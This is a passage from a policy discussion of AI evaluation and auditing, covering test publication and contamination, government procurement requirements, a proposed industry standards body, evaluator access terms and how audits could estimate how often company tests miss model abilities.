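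The comparison with encryption is limited because a published AI test can contaminate the next model's training data, whereas a published encryption method stays secure as long as its key is secret. Publishing only the methods and some example tasks would avoid much of this problem. Taylor's first choices for public tests are defence against biological threats, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material, because these fields already have communities of experts.

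He also suggests that the government use its purchasing power. Agencies could buy only AI systems that come with evidence of what somebody checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the result is. This requires no agreement about catastrophic risk, because a hospital or tax office needs to know a system's error rate anyway. It would do little about dangerous models that the government does not buy.

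Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body instead. According to Taylor, the leading companies would fund it, and it would test models that they volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Industry-funded tests can still produce unwelcome results, as trials paid for by Sarepta and Flow Neuroscience did. But the FDA could demand those trials and examine the data, whereas the proposed body could not require companies to submit their models.

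Key AI companies have now promised outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The terms of access determine what evaluators can learn. METR, for example, had to negotiate the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions, and could lose access for criticising them. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. It would also let evaluators choose which model version to test and ask for the private version of a risk report before the public one appears.

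The Illinois audits could provide such a right from 2028, but if auditors check only whether a company has followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass. Auditors who can also rerun a sample of the tests, with better tools and more attempts, could find out how often the company's tests miss an ability the model has. In the worked example, that miss rate determines whether a negative result is useful evidence.

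An annual audit of an AI company will usually describe models that the company has already replaced. Auditors would do better to examine the methods the company uses on every new model, and to return whenever those methods change.
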